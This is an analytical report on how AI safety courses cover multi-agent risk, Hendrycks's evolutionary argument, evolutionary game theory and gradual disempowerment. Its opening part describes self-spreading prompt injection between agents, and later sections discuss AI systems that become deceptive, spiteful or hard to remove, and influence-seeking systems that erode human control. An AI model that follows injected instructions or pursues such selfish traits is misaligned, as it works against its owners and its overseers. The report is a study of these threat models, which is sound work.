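### Do multi-agent questions come in as security?

Stanford's CS120 best supports the idea that safety courses first introduce multi-agent questions as security problems, because its teachers added multi-agent systems to a lecture on attacks. A 2026 course at the University of Southern California also put a paper on information leaking between language-model agents in a week on "backdoor and jailbreak attacks". Even a University of Washington course that starts from multi-agent learning covers language models that learn together in the same lecture as red teaming, where one model can learn to attack while another learns to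 resist.

Some courses also teach multi-agent topics outside security. Toronto's course covers attacks on agents in week 4 and the game theory of agents in week 7. Stanford's governance lecturers approach agents through planning, exploration and the difficulty of governing systems that nobody controls centrally. Princeton covers an attack that spreads between models in its week on robustness, while its multi-agent meeting has papers on communication and cooperation as well as one on attacks. Security lectures don't always cover multi-agent risk. Harvard gave a full session to jailbreaks, prompt injection and the protection of models, but none of its listed topics concerned several agents.

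Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of its owner's. *Prompt Infection*, the paper on Princeton's list, is about instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next, like a computer virus.

If each infected agent sends the message to three others and each recipient has a 30 per cent chance of being infected, an infected agent infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about ten agents. If the chance is 40 per cent, each infected agent infects 1.2 others on average. After 20 steps, the message has reached about 225 agents and is still spreading, provided enough uninfected agents remain. In a test of a single agent, 30 and 40 per cent would look like similar results. The developers could also leave the agents as they are and limit each to two contacts,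 which would end the outbreak at the 40 per cent rate after about five agents.

Many of the failures in the Hammond report, though, involve no attacker. Multi-agent security is one of the report's seven risk factors, so a course that teaches only that factor leaves out the other six. When model X offers 30 points and model Y insists on 40, neither has attacked the other, and a better defence against attacks wouldn't help them reach a deal. Nor would it have stopped two ordinary sellers' pricing programs from raising the price of a textbook to $24 million.

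## Did the evolutionary argument spread beyond the textbook?

Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, that competition will favour AI systems with selfish traits, has hardly spread as required reading. Outside his own teaching materials, the clearest example is the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, where participants spend 15 minutes on it. Several other courses teach similar ideas, but counting them as the same argument would greatly overstate its spread. Some treat selection pressure as one of many causes of trouble, and others teach evolutionary game theory, in which cooperation can win. BlueDot Impact offers a session on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose control of society even if no AI system were selfish.

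### Courses that assign the argument

The Cooperative AI Foundation's course uses *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* to explain why future agents may be less accommodating than today's. It assigns the abstract, the introduction and the start of the overview, stopping just before the part on the structure of the argument, so participants learn what Hendrycks expects without working through his case for each premise. The reading takes 15 of the section's 124 required minutes, or about 1 per cent of the course.

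None of the section's exercises cover the paper, and the readings don't include a reply to it, such as Boudry and Friederich's. Students who use the textbook get more practice. The Center for AI Safety's *Evolutionary Pressures*, the online version of section 7.5, has review questions on "generalized Darwinism", which applies ideas about natural selection outside biology, and on why AI development might meet Lewontin's three conditions.

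The other evidence that the argument spread is weaker. Hendrycks has a set of slides on it marked "Introduction to ML Safety", the name of another of his courses, but these don't show that it reached anyone else's course. On 17 February 2026, Mahler Revsine gave a talk on Hendrycks's paper to a Johns Hopkins University group that studies deep learning in genomics. This shows interest from biologists, but it was a single talk rather than a course. Clawdemy's *References*, the reading list of a self-study site, includes section 7.5 as background for part of one lesson, which mostly follows the textbook's material on game theory and cooperation. The site is weak evidence because it has no named author and no indication of how many people use it. In Toronto, section 7.5 appears only as part of a suggested textbook.

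MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2024) required students to read an older evolutionary argument, Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. Butler thought machines were developing much as living things do, only faster, and that people would end up serving them as dogs and horses serve people. Hendrycks's critics point out that dogs became docile because humans bred them. In Butler's version, humans breed the machines but still end up serving them, because they keep improving machines they have come to depend on.

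The MIT session covered the history and future of human agency. Its guest, Jason Crawford, planned to argue that people's control over their lives has grown over time, and then to discuss whether the trend might reverse. Students therefore encountered the evolutionary idea alongside a case against it, which the Foundation's section doesn't include.

### Selection pressure as one risk factor among seven

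The Cooperative AI Foundation also requires the section on selection pressures in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, in its 80-minute reading on complex systems. The paper describes selection at two levels. Training adjusts a single agent, much as growth shapes a single animal. Developers, customers and regulators then decide which models people use, copy or ban, which is more like evolution. Hendrycks focuses mainly on the second level and thinks natural selection may dominate AI development. Hammond and colleagues consider training the most obvious pressure today and say only that the replacement of models after release could become more relevant.

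They name three ways in which selection can produce undesirable agents. One is competition, for which they cite Hendrycks and several others. Evolution may have given humans traits such as vengefulness and dishonesty, and AI systems that train against rivals could acquire similar ones, especially if developers judge them by their performance relative to other agents.

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. If a developer keeps the agents that earn the most points, this spiteful habit will disappear, because it always loses the agent a point. If the developer keeps whichever of two agents is ahead, the habit will spread, because each use gains the agent 2 points on its rival. The effect weakens as the number of agents grows. Among ten agents, the spiteful one loses 1 point while the other nine lose an average of a third of a point, so it falls behind. By this arithmetic,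 spite improves an agent's position against the average only if there are fewer than four agents, so the way developers score their agents matters most when there are few competitors.

Models can also pick up bad traits from human data. People in negotiations often assume that whatever the other side gains they must lose, and a model that learns from their writing may make the same mistake. Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on this, since it concerns which traits spread, whatever their source. The third danger is unwanted capabilities. Competing agents keep finding and fixing weaknesses, and in one experiment agents playing a simple game of hide-and-seek learned to use tools in sophisticated ways.

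Hammond and colleagues don't conclude that selection will usually favour selfishness. They describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which groups of language-model agents played a repeated game where helping others meant giving up resources. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had succeeded. Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70 per cent and declined, while Gemini agents were the least steady and often fell below 60 per cent.

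The same kind of selection therefore had different results in different models. This is only limited evidence against expecting one outcome by default, because the researchers used models from 2024 and ran each group only five times. Each group also contained copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cooperative Claude agents would have lasted in a mixed market with less cooperative rivals, which is the kind of market Hendrycks's argument is about.

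Other courses that list the report may skip its section on selection pressures, which fills about four of its 48 pages. Readings in BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course averaged 18 minutes each, so a participant who spread that time evenly over the report would have had a minute and a half for the section.

### Evolution in which cooperation can win

In the fourth section of the Foundation's course, participants spend half an hour on *The Evolution of Trust*, a browser game that Nicky Case released in 2017. Each of two players can put a coin into a machine, which gives the other player three coins. If both put a coin in, each gains 2. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither does, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Case has characters with fixed habits play it repeatedly. Cooperators always put a coin in and cheaters never do. Copycats put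 one in the first time and then copy the other player's last move.

The characters play in a tournament of 25 players, in which everyone plays everyone else for ten rounds. Copies of the five highest scorers then replace the five lowest. Case's payoffs give the following scores.

| Tournament | Cooperators | Cheaters | Copycats | Score per cooperator | Score per cheater | Score per copycat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
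| 1 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 330 | 465 | 375 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 180 | 315 | 270 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 165 | 165 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 5 | none left | 15 | 60 |

Over the first three tournaments, the cheaters grow from 5 to 20, which looks like a demonstration of Hendrycks's argument. Cheaters and copycats tie in the third, and the table gives all five places to cheaters, the worst case for copycats. After that, the cheaters have no cooperators left to exploit and gain almost nothing from each other, while each copycat earns 20 from every other copycat. Copycats replace five cheaters in each later tournament, and after the seventh only copycats remain.

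Copycats would lose if the matches were shorter. In the fourth tournament, a copycat's score is 8 times the number of rounds in a match, minus 20, while a cheater always scores 15. Copycats therefore win if matches last at least five rounds, and cheaters win otherwise. Mistakes can also hurt copycats. If one copycat accidentally cheats another, the two take turns punishing each other and earn half as much as before.

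The Cooperative AI Foundation adds another 40 minutes of required exercises based on the game. Participants identify the features of the environment that helped particular characters, find counterparts to those features in real settings, and consider whether the copycat's properties would make a good cooperative agent in general. The course therefore spends 70 minutes on a kind of evolution that may favour cooperation, compared with 15 on Hendrycks's paper. This emphasis suits a course about remedies, because participants learn that the environment decides which traits spread and that people can change it.

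Hendrycks could accept everything in Case's game and still be worried, because the game's players are equals. Suppose an AI system gets only one coin, instead of three, when a person puts a coin in. It earns nothing from ten rounds of cooperation, since it puts in one coin and gets one back each time, but it earns one coin by cheating in the first round. In his slides, Hendrycks extends this point from reciprocity to reputation and trade. The copycats' victory shows how AI systems might come to cooperate with each other, but not that they would cooperate with us.

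Several universities teach evolutionary game theory too. The University of Waterloo's *Multiagent Systems* (2025) includes a paper by Santos and colleagues on reputation among its readings on cooperation. In their model, people help or refuse one another, observers judge them, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. A simple norm was enough to keep cooperation above 90 per cent. Under this norm, people gain a good reputation by helping someone in good standing or refusing someone in bad standing, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse. Selfish players do badly because soon nobody will help them.

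Dartmouth's *Game Theory and Artificial Intelligence* covers evolutionary games in week 1 and uses them in week 4 to study AI behaviour and "moral characters". The outline doesn't name readings, so the lecturer may have discussed Hendrycks's paper. Hendrycks first posted it in March 2023 and revised it that July, a few months before the course began.

*How to make a moral agent* (Moore and Gottlieb, 2026), a Stanford syllabus, assigns 45 pages by Brian Skyrms and Ken Binmore for a class on how cooperation emerged. Skyrms uses games such as the stag hunt to model how populations change, and in such models cooperation can either spread or die out. In the developers' stag hunt with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the threshold for choosing care was 64 per cent. With the same payoffs, in a large population of companies that copy whatever works, care spreads if more than 64 per cent are careful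 at the start, and racing spreads if fewer are.

*Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (Kuipers, 2026), from the University of Michigan, pairs the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod and Hamilton's classic paper on the evolution of cooperation, then devotes a class to the evolutionary origins of human cooperation. Four classes later, students read Vernor Vinge and Stuart Russell on AI safety and existential threats. Neither syllabus lists Hendrycks's paper. Both courses teach evolution mainly to explain why humans are moral, so their students are equipped to assess the evolutionary argument but may never hear of it.

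### Losing control without selfish machines

In April 2026, BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course taught gradual disempowerment only to participants who chose that topic over concentrated power, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work and so can't neglect them for long. If AI systems do the work, that dependence ends, and votes and purchases lose some of their influence. Wherever institutions already reward something harmful, AI systems will pursue it more efficiently. The losses also reinforce each other, since companies that gain wealth by automating can press governments for laws that favour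 more automation.

Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work and spending. If a quarter of the population goes on strike and stops paying, the government loses 20 per cent of its revenue and has to listen. If AI systems take over most of the work and people's share of revenue falls to 8 per cent, the same strike costs it 2 per cent.

| Step | Evolutionary argument | Gradual disempowerment |
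|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AI systems vary, resemble earlier versions and spread unequally | Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work |
| What competition rewards | Agents that gain from deception or are hard to remove | Companies and states that replace people with AI |
| What the AI systems are like | Increasingly selfish | Possibly obedient throughout |
| How people lose control | AI systems spread at their expense | Institutions no longer need them |
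| What would prevent it | Penalties on selfish systems, or less competition | Ways to keep institutions answerable to people |

The example of 1,000 office agents, ten of them self-serving, shows how the two arguments differ. If auditors removed those ten on the first day and no others ever appeared, the evolutionary argument would no longer apply. *Gradual Disempowerment* would apply almost unchanged, because the other 990 agents would still have replaced 990 office workers. A participant who had studied only one of the two arguments might recommend audits that leave people powerless, or protect people's jobs while selfish agents spread.

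The second argument also involves some selection. If companies that keep human staff go bankrupt and those that automate survive, selection is acting on the companies. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss culture in evolutionary terms, arguing that customs that badly harmed people tended to die out with them, and that this check weakens if AI systems create and pass on culture. The textbook's closest match to the BlueDot session is the part on free riding, where firms automate to get ahead of their competitors, rather than section 7.5.

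Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) combines the two lines of thought. In the first half, AI systems pursue whatever people can measure, and people slowly lose the ability to steer society towards what they really want. In the second half, he argues that influence-seeking patterns of behaviour tend to gain influence, and can come to dominate unless something suppresses them. Hendrycks made a similar argument four years later. Ngo's alignment curriculum required Christiano's essay in 2022, and MIT required it in 2024. The idea that selection favours power-seeking AI therefore reached course participants before Hendrycks wrote about it, although Christiano's essay contains little biology.

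The next table compares the courses. A dash means the published outline lists nothing that clearly fits, though a lecturer may still have covered the subject.

| Course | Evolutionary argument | Selection pressure as a risk factor | Evolutionary game theory | Loss of control without selfish AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Required, 15 min | Required, part of 80 min | Required, 70 min with exercises | — |
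| BlueDot, AGI Strategy (April 2026) | — | — | — | One of four options, 85 min |
| BlueDot, Technical AI Safety (January 2026) | — | Within a required report | — | — |
| Princeton seminar | — | Within a suggested report | — | — |
| Stanford governance | — | Within a listed report | — | — |
| Toronto | Within a suggested textbook | — | — | — |
| MIT, *Safeguarding the Future* | Butler's older version, required | — | — | First half of Christiano's essay, required |
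| Waterloo | — | — | One paper | — |
| Dartmouth | — | — | Weeks 1 and 4 | — |
| Stanford, *How to make a moral agent* | — | — | Required, 45 pages | — |
| Michigan | — | — | Required | — |

### Why so few courses adopted it

Course designers have explained some of their choices. The Cooperative AI Foundation assigns Hendrycks's paper because it needs reasons to expect selfish agents. BlueDot Impact says it redesigned its courses after interviewing experts more than 50 times and reviewing published safety strategies. The interviews covered how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how much it would cost to control, how fast it would reach bad actors, whether it would favour attack or defence, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. BlueDot then organised its plans around layers of defence, from preventing dangerous training to helping society adapt. Barak, at Harvard, has said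 he can't teach from other people's material. None of these statements mentions evolution, so they explain what the designers included but not why they left this argument out.

The rest is inference. Teachers may find the argument unpersuasive. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), wrote that he didn't understand why Hendrycks found it so convincing, and asked for a formal model of the kind biologists and economists use. Boudry and Friederich later criticised it at length. Teachers of game theory may well prefer Santos or Skyrms, who provide models. But a model is easy to write, as the example with 1,000 agents shows. Nobody has measured how large an advantage selfish agents really have, and the 10 per cent in that example is invented. Disagreement also hasn't kept other essays off reading lists. BlueDot, for example, assigns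 Nora Belrose's attack on an AI pause alongside a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence.

The argument may also fit badly into the usual plan of a safety course. In his slides, Hendrycks contrasts it with a view that focuses on the training objective. In that view, a single system pursues a flawed goal to the extreme and suddenly destroys humanity, and researchers look for one airtight solution. In the evolutionary view, there are many agents, some misalignment is inevitable, and people gradually lose their position. Ngo's curriculum and Barak's course spend most of their time on how one system could go wrong, so neither has an obvious week for discussing a population of agents. This explanation works less well for BlueDot's unit on the race, where the argument would fit easily.

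Teachers may also think they have already covered the evolutionary argument's practical lesson. Easing competition is one of Hendrycks's main remedies, and the prisoner's dilemma leads to the same advice with less theory. Since 2025 they have also been able to use *Gradual Disempowerment*, which doesn't depend on a disputed claim about selfishness. That can't explain earlier syllabuses, but it may be why BlueDot chose that paper over Hendrycks's argument for AGI Strategy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's decision to use the evolutionary argument fits this reasoning, because the Foundation had to explain where selfish players would come from. The prisoner's dilemma takes them for granted, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't need them.

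The conclusion that the argument mostly stayed with Hendrycks would be wrong if several teachers at other organisations or universities, with no connection to the Center for AI Safety, required the paper or section 7.5 and gave students time to discuss it. One more example would only make the Foundation less unusual. Further examples could exist on university sites that only enrolled students can open, or in courses that adopt the whole textbook. BlueDot's new session, "Competition and coordination problems", matters most because it is in the course that BlueDot recommends to beginners. The September syllabus doesn't list the session's readings, but if they include section 7.5, more people may now meet the evolutionary argument there than in all the other courses in the table.
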